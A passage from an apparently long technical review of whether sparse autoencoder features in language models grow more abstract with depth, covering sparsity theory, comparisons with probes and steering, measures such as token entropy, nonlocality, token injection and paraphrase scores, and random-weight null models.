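The effect is weaker for TopK SAEs, which have no penalty. Ma and colleagues show that if the SAE keeps the $K$ largest components, the expected surviving share is at most

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\,\big(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\big)$$

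With 100 directions and $K = 5$, this allows up to 63% of the variation to remain. The limit still falls as the number of directions grows, but not exponentially. Only this weaker result therefore applies to layer studies that use TopK SAEs, such as Sainsbury and colleagues' work on clinical records.

The theorem's most important idealisation is that the variation averages out to zero, which leaves the cue as the only thing all the reasoning texts have in common. If the model also had a direction for, say, checking an earlier step, and used it whatever the wording, that direction would be as stable as the cue and would survive in the same way. The theorem shows that sparsity favours stable components over ones spread across many directions. Whether the stable components are words, and whether abstract meanings are spread out, are empirical questions about the model.

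Real SAEs also differ from the idealised one because they have to learn their dictionaries, whose directions overlap, and they compute activations in a single step instead of solving for the best ones. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of SAE training. In those experiments, adding a few typical tokens to unrelated text activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate reasoning features, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

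### How the bias could distort a layer chart

Even given the theorem, layer charts can understate abstraction as well as exaggerate it. If late layers represent a passage's argument across hundreds of directions, an SAE would lose most of that representation and use its features for stable cues instead. The chart would then show too few abstract features in the layers where the model had the most abstract content.

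The chart would overcount abstract features if features that fire on cue words received abstract labels, such as "self-correction" for a feature that fires on "wait". If such features were more common in later layers, the chart would rise with depth even if every feature on it was token-level.

The strength of the bias may also vary with depth. In the example with 100 directions, doubling $b$ while keeping $\lambda$ the same raises the surviving share from 0.24% to 8.5%. If activations became larger in later layers, more of the variation would survive there, and features would seem to change in kind when only the scale had changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by rescaling every layer's activations to the same average size before training.

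### Features as hypotheses

Peng and colleagues defend SAEs on narrower grounds, as powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better at acting on known ones. They call a concept unknown if a researcher couldn't have named it in advance as the answer to a question, even if it is familiar once named. For example, a researcher who asks whether a text mentions dogs is starting from a known concept, while one who asks which concepts make people click on a headline is looking for an unknown one.

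They give two main examples. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on representations of news headlines, selected the features that best predicted engagement, and treated each feature's label as a hypothesis. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models or prompting a language model did. Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of SAEs to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", they found an active feature for "rabbit", the word that would end the second line. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme in advance, which they then confirmed by intervention.

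In both cases, researchers needed the features only as a source of ideas. Once a feature's label has suggested a concept, they can mark which headlines contain it and check whether those headlines get more clicks. They no longer need the activations, so it doesn't matter much if the feature misses some headlines or fires on a few irrelevant ones. Those errors would directly harm the results if researchers relied on the feature itself to detect or control the concept.

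Peng and colleagues also count the precision of SAE features as a strength. A feature that fired on all animals would have been little use for deciding whether the model had planned to write "rabbit". Critics object to this same precision, since a feature for "rabbit" may well be a feature for one word. Someone studying rhyme needs such a feature, but it may mislead someone who wants to know how abstract a layer is.

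### What the comparisons with simpler methods found

The claim that SAEs are weaker on known concepts rests mainly on two large comparisons. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) trained probes on 113 classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they selected up to 128 SAE features that differed most between positive and negative examples and trained a simple classifier on them. They then compared this classifier with five standard methods that use the model's activations directly.

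To keep the comparison fair, the researchers chose the best method for each task using separate validation data rather than the test results, first without SAE probes and then with them. When SAE probes were available, they were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no average advantage when training data was scarce or unbalanced, and they did worse when some of the training labels were wrong.

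Another test is more relevant to abstraction. The researchers trained probes on ordinary examples and tested them on altered ones, such as examples in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. If SAE features represented meaning regardless of wording, probes built on them should handle these changes well, but they often did worse than logistic regression on the original activations. The test covered only eight datasets, so it is modest evidence against the idea that SAE features are more abstract than the activations they come from.

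*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from existing feature labels, so each SAE feature only had to detect what its own label described. The detection score below is the chance that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well the output includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is.

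| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. It needs labelled examples but almost no training, and it beat the labelled SAE feature at both tasks.

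The most important result for layer charts is that the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the SAE feature that best separated the training examples. The dictionary usually contained a feature that could detect the concept reasonably well, but it often wasn't the one with that label. A chart that counts labels therefore relies on the part of the method that did badly in this test, which was choosing features by their labels.

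Peng and colleagues think these results have fairly ordinary explanations. An SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the original activation, so a probe on the original has more information to use. Prompting steers well because developers train models to follow instructions. Wu and colleagues themselves note that the labels they used are often skewed towards token-level concepts and miss higher-level ones, which explains at least part of the SAEs' poor performance.

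Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested whether better labels would improve steering. They matched features of Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches after removing features with little effect on the model's output. Steering with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, though not as well as prompting. The comparison favours SAEs, because it includes only the concepts that features matched best. Still, it shows that some features can steer towards what their labels describe, and that Wu and colleagues' scores partly reflect the quality of the labels.

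### Testing a layer trend by other means

If features are hypotheses, a layer chart is a good reason to run an experiment. But the check that Peng and colleagues recommend doesn't directly apply to layer claims. Researchers don't need activations to test whether headlines about protest get more clicks, but a layer claim is about what happens inside the model. They can start by marking which texts contain a concept, but they still have to test each layer with a method that doesn't depend on SAE features.

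Suppose a chart suggests that a model represents the Byzantine Empire as a subject only in later layers, while earlier layers respond to particular names. Difference in means could test this, but ordinary examples wouldn't be enough. In Wu and colleagues' results for Gemma-2-2B, the method detected concepts almost equally well at layer 10 (0.948) and layer 20 (0.946), and word counts alone did nearly as well. When the words in an example reveal its subject, even an early layer will have that information.

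The test therefore needs texts whose topic can't be identified from keywords alone. Some would describe the empire without its usual names, and others would use "byzantine" to mean needlessly complicated. Wu and colleagues generated examples of the second kind for their evaluation by asking a language model to use an ambiguous word in a different sense. If accuracy on these harder texts rose with depth while accuracy on ordinary texts stayed level, that would support the trend without relying on the SAE. A similar rise in a model with random weights would weaken that support.

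Treating features as hypotheses also limits what we can conclude from a chart of feature proportions. Finding an abstract feature at layer 20 is a reason to look for that abstraction there. Failing to find one at layer 3 is much weaker evidence that the abstraction is absent, because a dictionary needn't contain everything the model represents, and SAEs trained with different random seeds find partly different features. A claim that 40% of a layer's features are abstract requires the dictionary to be a fair sample of what the layer represents. A dictionary can contain useful concepts without being a fair sample, so finding them gives little reason to trust the percentage.

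### What defenders can reply

Defenders of layer claims don't need SAEs to be unbiased. Suppose a share $p$ of what a layer represents is token-level, and that anything abstract has a probability $m$ of showing up as a token-level feature anyway. The measured token-level share is then

$$q = p + (1-p)\,m$$

If $m$ is 0.5 at every layer and $p$ falls from 80% to 40%, $q$ falls from 90% to 70%. The bias halves the measured trend but doesn't change its direction. On this view, the findings of Dooms and Wilhelm and of Bhalla and colleagues would make a measured rise in abstraction more impressive, because it appeared despite an SAE's bias toward tokens.

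The reply depends on $m$ staying roughly constant. If $m$ rose from 0.5 to 0.83 over the same layers, $q$ would stay at 90% despite the change in $p$. If $m$ fell from 0.5 to 0.25, $q$ would fall from 80% to 70% even if $p$ stayed at 60%. The formula also leaves out token-level features that receive abstract labels. A study that uses this defence has to show that its SAEs work about equally well at each depth, for example by comparing their reconstruction quality.

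There is some evidence that SAEs do pick up differences between layers. Dooms and Wilhelm measured how much of the preceding text a feature needs before it starts to fire. At layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, very short stretches were enough, while some features at layer 10 needed more. In Gemma-3-4B, Ma and colleagues measured how concentrated each feature's activation is on its 30 strongest tokens, and found it less concentrated in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. This fits a peak of semantic features in the middle layers, as in Guo and colleagues' chart for GPT-2 XL, better than a steady rise towards the last layer. Neither comparison included a model with random weights.

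Defenders can also argue that better training will recover the missing abstraction. Temporal SAEs are the best evidence so far, but Bhalla and colleagues trained them on only one layer of each model in their main experiments. The design also fixes the share of high-level features at 20%, so counting those features wouldn't show how layers differ. A layer study with Temporal SAEs would need another measure, such as how well the high-level features predict a text's subject.

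Later work tries to relax the assumptions behind Temporal SAEs. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes giving every feature its own timescale instead of assigning some to a high-level group beforehand. That would suit layer studies better, because the share of slow features could differ from layer to layer. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) objects that Temporal SAEs must reproduce the activation at every token, which rewards surface detail, and proposes learning from longer stretches of text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) points out that conceptual features often fire at scattered positions instead of persisting across adjacent tokens, and trains SAEs on the average activation over a span.

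Averaging activations over a passage creates a new difficulty for layer claims. At layer 0, the average depends almost entirely on which words the passage contains and how often. An SAE trained on these averages could learn a feature for medicine just because medical texts use medical words, before the model has done any processing. Researchers who find topic features in a later layer this way would need to show that those features are missing, or at least much weaker, at layer 0.

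## How to tell a token-level feature from an abstract one

After layer 0, the architecture no longer guarantees that features are token-level, so researchers have to measure what makes each one fire. An abstract feature should fire on a meaning however it is worded, and should not fire on the typical words alone. The measures that take the least work don't test either condition directly. Token entropy depends only on which tokens a feature fires on, and feature nonlocality depends only on how much of the preceding text affects the feature. Tests that rewrite the text check the two conditions more directly, but they take more work and have errors of their own.

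### Token entropy

Token entropy describes how widely a feature's activation spreads over the vocabulary. To compute it, a researcher runs the model on a large sample of text, adds up the feature's activation separately for each token type, and divides by the total. The formula is the same as for category entropy, with $p_v$ as the share that falls on token type $v$ and the result in bits:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

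A feature that fires on only one token type has an entropy of 0 bits. If 90% of the activation falls on one type and 10% on another, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or 0.47 bits. An even split over 16 types gives 4 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of token types, which is about 1.4 for the 90/10 split and 16 for the even split.

Token entropy improves on counting token types, as Sainsbury and colleagues did with hospital records. Suppose one feature has 99% of its activation on one token and the last 1% spread evenly over 29 others, while a second feature responds equally to all 30. Both features have a count of 30, but the first has a token entropy of 0.13 bits and the second 4.9 bits.

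Token entropy can overstate or understate how abstract a feature is. A feature that fires equally on 64 common surnames scores 6 bits, even though a list of those surnames would reproduce it without any context. A feature that fires on "bank" only when the text is about rivers scores 0 bits, because it fires on a single token type. A feature that fires on every "bank" gets the same score, although only the river feature needs context.

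These errors can distort a chart of average entropy by layer. The average rises when a layer merges synonyms into one feature, even if it uses no context to do so, and falls when a layer splits words by sense, even though it now uses more context.

The result also depends on the choice of text. Ma and colleagues also took just the 100 features at each layer that best distinguish reasoning from other text, and calculated the share of each feature's activation that fell on its 30 strongest tokens. In Gemma-3-12B, the average share at layers 17, 22 and 27 was 0.53, 0.46 and 0.52 when the reasoning texts were mathematics problems, and 0.64, 0.62 and 0.71 when they were questions from many fields. In both this model and Gemma-3-4B, changing the dataset at any one layer made a larger difference than moving between any two layers on the same dataset. This is partly because each dataset picks out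 different features, but a trend with depth is still hard to interpret if a change of text can have a larger effect.

### Feature nonlocality

Lin and colleagues designed feature nonlocality to measure the use of context without labels or a language model as judge. Let $z_a$ be the activation of feature $a$ at position $T$, and let $x_t$ be the input embedding at position $t$, which is the vector the model looks up for that token before any layer acts. The influence of position $t$ is

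$$J_a(t) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert_2^2$$

The gradient inside the bars measures how fast the activation changes when the embedding at $t$ moves slightly. Dividing each influence by the total turns them into shares, and the nonlocality is the entropy of those shares:

$$p_a(t) = \frac{J_a(t)}{\sum_{t'} J_a(t')}, \qquad H_a = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_a(t)\log_2 p_a(t)$$

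The calculation is the same as for token entropy, except that each share belongs to a position in a text instead of a vocabulary entry. For each feature, the researchers usually took the 32 places in a corpus where it fired most strongly, computed the entropy over the 128 tokens ending at each one, and averaged the results. The maximum score is therefore $\log_2 128$, or 7 bits.

At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a feature for the name "Robert" scores 1.0 bits, the same as an even spread over two positions. A feature for relative clauses scores 3.1 bits (about nine positions), and a feature for expressions of uncertainty scores 5.1 bits (about 34).

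Labels are a poor guide to these differences. The uncertainty feature is labeled "conditional language and uncertainty expressions". Another feature in the same dictionary, labeled "conditional language indicating possibility or potential outcomes", scores only 1.4 bits. When Lin and colleagues grouped features by the similarity of their labels, each group covered most of the range of nonlocality. Features with similar decoder directions had much more similar scores, even when their labels had no obvious connection.

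Nonlocality still doesn't measure abstraction, because its formula depends on how many positions have influence but not on which ones. If the single word "river" decides whether the "bank" feature fires, the influence divides between two positions and the score is at most 1 bit. A feature that fires inside parentheses could depend almost entirely on an opening bracket 40 tokens earlier and score close to 0. Conversely, a feature for Russian text, or for a page laid out as a table, may draw a little evidence from every token and score high without representing what the text means.

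The gradient also measures only the effect of very small changes. Replacing a word can have a large effect on a feature even if slightly changing the word's embedding has almost none. A feature that fires only at the first position in a text automatically scores 0 because there is nothing earlier for it to depend on, and most of the jailbreak-defence features got their zeros this way.

### The rise with depth

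The rise and mid-network plateau that Lin and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B also appear in their results for other Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The curves are nearly the same for encyclopedia articles, school mathematics problems and Python code, though slightly higher for the mathematics problems and slightly lower for the code.

The scores of individual features are less stable than the averages. At each of several depths, the researchers ranked 2,000 features separately on each of the three corpora and calculated how well the rankings agreed. Each score is an average over a limited number of firings, so even a perfect measure would give a rank correlation below 1. The figures below correct for this.

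| Model | About 20% of the way through | About 50% | About 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

Agreement is good in two of the models and moderate in Llama. It is lower in later layers, so a single corpus is least reliable for describing the features that are supposed to be most abstract.

The main difficulty for a claim about layers is that the features broadly follow the residual stream, which becomes more nonlocal with depth. If the vectors an SAE reconstructs depend on more token positions in later layers, its features probably will too, whatever concepts they represent.

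Mixing alone can produce such a rise. Suppose every layer replaces the vector at each of 128 positions with 90% of itself plus 10% of the average over all positions. Although this network has learned nothing, the nonlocality at any position is 0.06 bits after 5 layers, 0.75 bits after 13 and 5.0 bits after 26. With more layers it would approach the 7-bit maximum.

Features in real models level off well below the maximum, which the toy network would not do. The plateau might therefore reflect something the model has learned about which words matter, or it could come from the architecture. The residual stream tends to grow with depth, so each further layer changes it proportionally less. Lin and colleagues tested only trained models, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

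### Token injection

Measures of spread describe a feature's behaviour on ordinary text, while in token injection a researcher inserts the feature's typical tokens into an unrelated passage. If the feature fires, those tokens are enough to explain much of its behaviour. The theorem about stable cues predicts that many features identified as reasoning features will fail this test by firing on the inserted tokens.

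Ma and colleagues started from features that a common method would identify as reasoning features. They took 1,000 texts that contain step-by-step reasoning and 1,000 passages of general web text, and cut each off at 64 tokens. For each text they recorded a feature's highest activation at any token. They then compared the two groups using Cohen's $d$, the difference between the averages in units of the typical spread:

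$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{pooled}}$ is the standard deviation within the groups. The 100 features with the highest $d$ became the candidates. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses reasoning features by how active they are at words associated with human reasoning, which makes the risk of selecting word detectors even more obvious.

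Ma and colleagues tested 22 configurations. The 14 main ones used layers 17, 22 and 27 of Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-4B and layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, each with two reasoning datasets. One dataset contains hard mathematics problems and the other contains questions from many fields. Six more configurations cover Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B, and the last two repeat one of the main configurations with other ways of ranking the candidates.

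For each candidate feature, the researchers found the single tokens, pairs and triples on which it fired most strongly. They then tried eight ways of inserting these tokens into web text. Four inserted three single tokens at the start, scattered through the passage, in place of random words, or as a list with commas. The others inserted pairs or triples, sometimes with the tokens that usually come before them. The researchers calculated $d$ again with 500 unaltered passages and 500 altered ones, and classified the feature by the strategy that had the strongest effect.

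| Class | Effect of injection ($d$) | Chance that an altered passage activates the feature more than an unaltered one |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 71% or more |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 64% to 71% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56% to 64% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | below 56% for most |

The last column is a rough guide because its conversion assumes that activations follow normal distributions with equal spread. An effect of 0 would give 50%.

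Across the main configurations, a few tokens could activate 45% to 90% of candidates, counting all three token-driven classes. Across the other eight configurations, the range was 43% to 96%. The range for the main configurations was 59% to 94% in an earlier version of the paper, so these figures depend somewhat on details of the analysis.

The totals also combine large effects with small ones. In Gemma-2-2B, with questions from many fields, 43 of the 100 candidates count as token-driven, but 35 of them only weakly and one strongly. In Llama-3.1-8B, with mathematics problems, the total is 83, and 37 of those are strongly token-driven. It is fair to describe many of Llama's candidates as features that a few tokens can activate, but for most of the 43 in Gemma-2-2B, tokens are more accurately described as a minor influence.

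Choosing the best of eight strategies is unlikely to explain the positive results, because with 500 passages in each group, chance alone would push a feature past the lowest threshold less than 1% of the time. The comparison with unaltered text is a more serious concern, because inserting any tokens disrupts a passage. In Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, adding the tokens at the start was the most effective strategy for 70% of the candidates. Inserting unrelated tokens in the same places would show how much of the effect depends on the particular tokens.

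The average effect at each layer was as follows.

| Model | Layer | Mathematics problems | Questions from many fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 17 | 1.27 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27 | 1.04 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 | 1.40 | 1.08 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22 | 1.41 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27 | 1.47 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

If features became less dependent on particular tokens with depth, these numbers would fall from layer 17 to layer 27. They fall for the general questions, though in the larger model the whole drop comes between layers 17 and 22. The mathematics problems show no such pattern, and in the smaller model the effect rises slightly. Ma and colleagues deliberately left out the early layers, which they expected to be mostly lexical, so the experiment can't test whether features change between the beginning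 and the middle of a network.

They also compared the size of the activations at layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B. The candidates' average activation was 417 on unaltered web text, 550 on web text with a few injected tokens, and 558 on reasoning text. The corresponding medians were 26, 69 and 144. Injection therefore raised the average almost to its level on reasoning text, but made up only about a third of the difference in medians.

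Token injection is a better test for reasoning features than for features of most other topics. Adding "wait" to a recipe doesn't turn it into reasoning, so a reasoning feature shouldn't fire there. But adding "Constantinople" to a recipe does introduce the Byzantine Empire as a subject, at least briefly. A fully abstract feature for the empire might reasonably fire, and the test would wrongly class it as token-driven.

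### Whether nonlocality agrees with token injection

Lin and colleagues repeated the injection experiment on the DeepSeek model and, at layer 19, got almost the same class sizes as Ma and colleagues. They then checked whether the context-dependent features had higher nonlocality than the token-driven ones. The AUC in the table is the probability that a random context-dependent feature has higher nonlocality than a random token-driven one, where 0.5 is chance level.

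| Layer | AUC | Average for token-driven features | Average for context-dependent features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 4.03 bits | 4.57 bits |
| 11 | 0.77 | 4.13 bits | 4.59 bits |
| 12 | 0.84 | 4.19 bits | 4.71 bits |
| 19 | 0.73 | 4.38 bits | 4.68 bits |

Two quite different methods therefore agree on the order of about three quarters or more of such pairs. This is useful support for nonlocality, but the comparison omits the partially and weakly token-driven features, which are presumably harder to place. The rank correlation between nonlocality and the effect of injection was between −0.39 and −0.46.

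The averages suggest that nonlocality is much safer for comparing features within a layer than as an absolute scale. Even the token-driven features average more than 4 bits, equivalent to an even spread over more than 16 positions, although a few inserted tokens are enough to activate them. Their average also rises by 0.35 bits from layer 10 to layer 19, more than the difference between the two classes at layer 19. The SAE at layer 19 has a larger dictionary and different training data, so depth isn't the only possible reason. Whatever the reason, a study that classed every feature above 4.3 bits as context-dependent would find more such features at layer 19, even if token injection gave the same proportions at both depths.

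### Counterexamples and paraphrases

A feature that resists token injection could still respond to something simpler than reasoning, such as a style of writing. Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to examine up to 20 context-dependent features per configuration. Gemini received each feature's strongest tokens and example texts, and proposed a pattern that might explain them. It then wrote five texts with the pattern but no reasoning, and five with reasoning but without the pattern.

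The researchers ran these texts through the model under study. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half the highest level seen on reasoning texts. A text with reasoning counted as a false negative if the feature's activation stayed below 5% of that level. The search stopped after three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds. None of the 248 features they examined met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

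One of these features, from layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B, fires on a passage where the writer plans how to explain image captioning. Gemini proposed that it responds to a sentence pattern in which a purpose ("To reach...") is followed by words like "first", "then" and "must". The feature fired strongly on directions for tourists walking to a ruined temple. It did not fire on a paraphrase about image captioning that avoided the pattern.

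The temple directions rule out a feature for reasoning, but they might fit one for the fairly abstract idea of planning a series of steps. The paraphrase counts against a planning feature too, if it still contains a plan. Some of Gemini's paraphrases probably lost some of the original content as well as the wording. One, written for another feature, only states that machine learning benefits healthcare and lists its uses, so a reasoning feature should not activate on it.

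It is also hard to judge how strict this test is. The search makes up to 50 attempts to produce false positives for a feature and up to 50 to produce false negatives, and three successes of each kind are enough to end it. Ma and colleagues do not report running the same procedure on a positive control, which would be a representation known to follow a meaning across different wordings. Without one, a result of zero could be due to the features, the strictness of the test, or both.

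Lin and colleagues used a more gradual measure, adapted from the same research. For each place where a feature fires, they compared the original text with a paraphrase of similar length and with a shuffled version that has the same tokens in random order. Retention is the fraction of the original activation that survives,

$$R(z) = \frac{z - z_{\text{base}}}{z_{\text{orig}} - z_{\text{base}}}$$

where $z_{\text{base}}$ is the activation on an unrelated text. The score is the difference between the median retentions:

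$$S = \mathrm{med}\,R(z_{\text{paraphrase}}) - \mathrm{med}\,R(z_{\text{shuffled}})$$

A feature that keeps 60% of its activation after paraphrasing and 20% after shuffling has a score of 0.4 (0.6 − 0.2). A detector for particular words might keep 30% after paraphrasing and 100% after shuffling, for a score of −0.7.

Across 96 reasoning candidates, this score had a statistically significant but weak rank correlation with nonlocality (0.27), so nonlocality can't replace a paraphrase test. The median score also rose steadily from the token-driven class to the context-dependent one.

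The paraphrase score can also misclassify features. A shuffled article about medicine is still about medicine, so an abstract feature for the subject may stay active after shuffling and score near 0. A feature for "insulin" may stay active under most paraphrases because the word has no common synonym. Shuffling is much better at separating features that depend on sentence structure from those that depend on vocabulary than at separating features for abstract topics from features for lists of words.

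### Reasoning candidates and whole dictionaries

The injection results classify 45% to 90% of the candidate features as token-driven, but in most configurations the candidates are only the top 100 of 16,384 features, or 0.6% of the dictionary. Ma and colleagues selected them because they separate two kinds of text that differ in vocabulary as well as in reasoning. Recording only the highest activation in each text also favours features that respond sharply to one word. And a 64-token passage contains little more than the opening of an argument, where phrases such as "Let's break down" are most common.

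The choice of dataset also changes which features become candidates. In the two Gemma-3 models, only 11 to 32 of each layer's top 100 features appeared on both datasets' lists. A rate measured on one list may not hold for the other, let alone for features on neither.

The rate for a whole dictionary could be higher or lower, because a dictionary also contains features for names and word endings, which nobody would propose as reasoning features, and topic features that were not selected. One measurement by Lin and colleagues suggests that selected features are not unusually token-level. At layer 19 of the DeepSeek model, 212 features fired at least 100 times as often on reasoning text as on ordinary chat. Their average nonlocality was 5.56 bits, compared with 5.05 for the whole dictionary. Dooms and Wilhelm's estimates for GPT-2 Small cover whole dictionaries, but they come from a test with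 isolated tokens and can't be combined with injection rates.

Supporting a claim about layers requires testing a random sample of features from every layer on the same texts. These experiments show only that, in several models and at several depths, activation contrasts don't reliably identify reasoning features.

### Is the definition too strict?

Ma and colleagues count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it fires reliably on reasoning in many fields, does not fire on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, and remains stable when someone rewrites the reasoning in another style. Critics can object that people express reasoning through words like "therefore", so a good reasoning feature might also fire on those words and fail the test because of a few false alarms. A model might also spread its reasoning over many features, none of which would pass alone.

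Ma and colleagues reply that the strictness is intentional. Muennighoff and colleagues raised a model's accuracy on competition mathematics by replacing the token that ends its thinking with the word "wait". A feature that only makes "wait" more likely could therefore improve results without representing any reasoning, so neither a correlation with reasoning text nor a better test score is enough to show that it does. Ma and colleagues add that their results count against treating single features as representations of reasoning, but don't rule out features that respond to both a cue and the reasoning, or reasoning spread over many features.

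A pass-or-fail standard works well for studies that claim to have found a reasoning feature. It is less useful for comparing layers, because it may be that no feature passes at any depth. Suppose a feature at layer 5 fires on "wait" and one at layer 20 fires on first-person planning in a dozen phrasings. Both fail, although the second is much closer to representing a meaning. Comparing layers requires graded results, such as the effect of injection or the paraphrase score.

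### What each measure detects and misses

| Measure | What it detects | Abstract or context-dependent features it can miss | Other features that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Activation on many token types | A feature for one sense of one word | A fixed list of words |
| Feature nonlocality | Influence from many positions | A feature that depends on one earlier word | Features for a language or page layout; token-driven features in deep layers |
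| Token injection | Whether typical tokens are enough to activate the feature | A topic feature whose typical words bring the topic with them | A fixed phrase longer than three tokens; a style of writing |
| Counterexamples | Whether a proposed meaning holds in new texts | A mostly reliable feature that fails in a few of many attempts | A feature for a pattern that the language model doesn't think of |
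| Paraphrase score | Whether activation survives rewording better than shuffling | A topic feature that survives both | A feature for a word without common synonyms |

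## What random models and random dictionaries show

Researchers can test how much of a trend with depth comes from learning by repeating the analysis on a null model, which resembles the original but lacks whatever the claim is about. If the null model gives the same result, that result is not evidence for the claim.

Adebayo and colleagues made this check well known in 2018 with a study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. When they replaced a model's learned weights with random ones, some methods still highlighted much the same parts. Those maps looked sensible but depended more on the image than on the model. A year later, Hewitt and Liang devised a similar check for probes. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and trained a probe to predict it. A probe can only do this by memorising words, so a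 probe that does this well may also be memorising words on a real task. They therefore judged a probe by how much better it did on the real task than on the random one.

An SAE study involves two trained networks, the language model and the SAE. Researchers can randomize the language model or part of the SAE to test whether that network's training affects the result.

### SAEs on language models with random weights

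Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment with random language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of the smallest models and at every fourth layer of the largest. Each SAE had 64 features for every entry in the activation vector, or about 262,000 features per layer in the largest model, with 32 features active per token.

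They did this for five versions of each model, which differ in their token embeddings and in their layers.

| Version | Embeddings | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Learned | Random, with the mean and variance of each learned weight matrix |
| Re-randomized throughout | Random, with the learned mean and variance | Random, with the learned mean and variance |
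| Step 0 | The model's own starting values | The model's own starting values |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Learned |

The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B write a label for each one. The auto-interpretation score measured how well the same language model could use a feature's label to recognise the tokens on which the feature fires.

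The trained and random models often got similar scores. In Pythia-6.9B, their scores overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap was narrower in larger models. The pattern persisted when Heap and colleagues trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text, and when they varied the dictionary size and the number of active features in Pythia-160M.

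The examples from the random models help explain the scores. In Pythia-6.9B with random layers, a layer 12 feature fires on the word "small", and its label mentions adjectives that describe size. In the fully re-randomized version, a layer 20 feature fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label describes nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Someone sorting features by label would probably call this one abstract, although it responds to a single token in a network that has learned nothing.

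An average score also doesn't show how many features are simple. Suppose a trained layer has 80 single-token features that score 0.9 and 20 abstract features that score 0.7 because they are harder to describe. The average is 0.86. A random layer with 100 single-token features would have the same average if they scored 0.86, and a higher one if they scored 0.9.

Trends in the score across layers can also mislead. In the Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, scores generally fell with depth in both random and trained versions, so a decline in a trained model does not by itself show that later features are more complex and therefore harder to label. The amount of data used to train the SAE can also affect the trend. In Pythia-1B, scores dropped sharply with depth for SAEs trained on only a million tokens, but not for those trained on a billion.

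### The measure that did separate them

Heap and colleagues also calculated token entropy from each feature's strongest examples. It rose with depth in the trained models, but was generally lower in the random models and did not rise.

Given these results, a high auto-interpretation score doesn't show that a model learned the features in a late layer, so high-scoring labels add little support to a chart of labels. But the rise in token entropy needs some explanation beyond the architecture and the text, because the random models had both and didn't show the same rise. This is the best evidence so far that training is responsible for at least one trend with depth.

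A rise in token entropy is not enough to establish abstraction, because entropy can also rise when features become incoherent. Features in the noise control had high token entropy at every layer, yet their labels did no better than chance. To check for this, Heap and colleagues compared the entropy and label score of individual features in Pythia-6.9B. In the random models, features that fired on more varied tokens tended to have worse labels. That relationship was weaker in the trained model, where some features had both high entropy and accurate labels. These are the most promising candidates for abstract features, although a feature for common surnames could also have both. A claim about layers would be stronger if the share of such features rose with depth.

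The experiment provides less evidence about dependence on context. The rise in nonlocality that Lin and colleagues found could appear in a random model even though the rise in token entropy did not, because random attention mixes positions but leaves the current token's vector in the residual stream. Measuring nonlocality in the random Pythia models would show whether it rises in those models.

### Choosing a null model for a layer claim

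A layer claim is about a change between layers, so the random model's change is the right comparison, not its value at one layer. If $m(\ell)$ is a measure of abstraction at layer $\ell$, the part of the change between layers $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ that the null model leaves unexplained is
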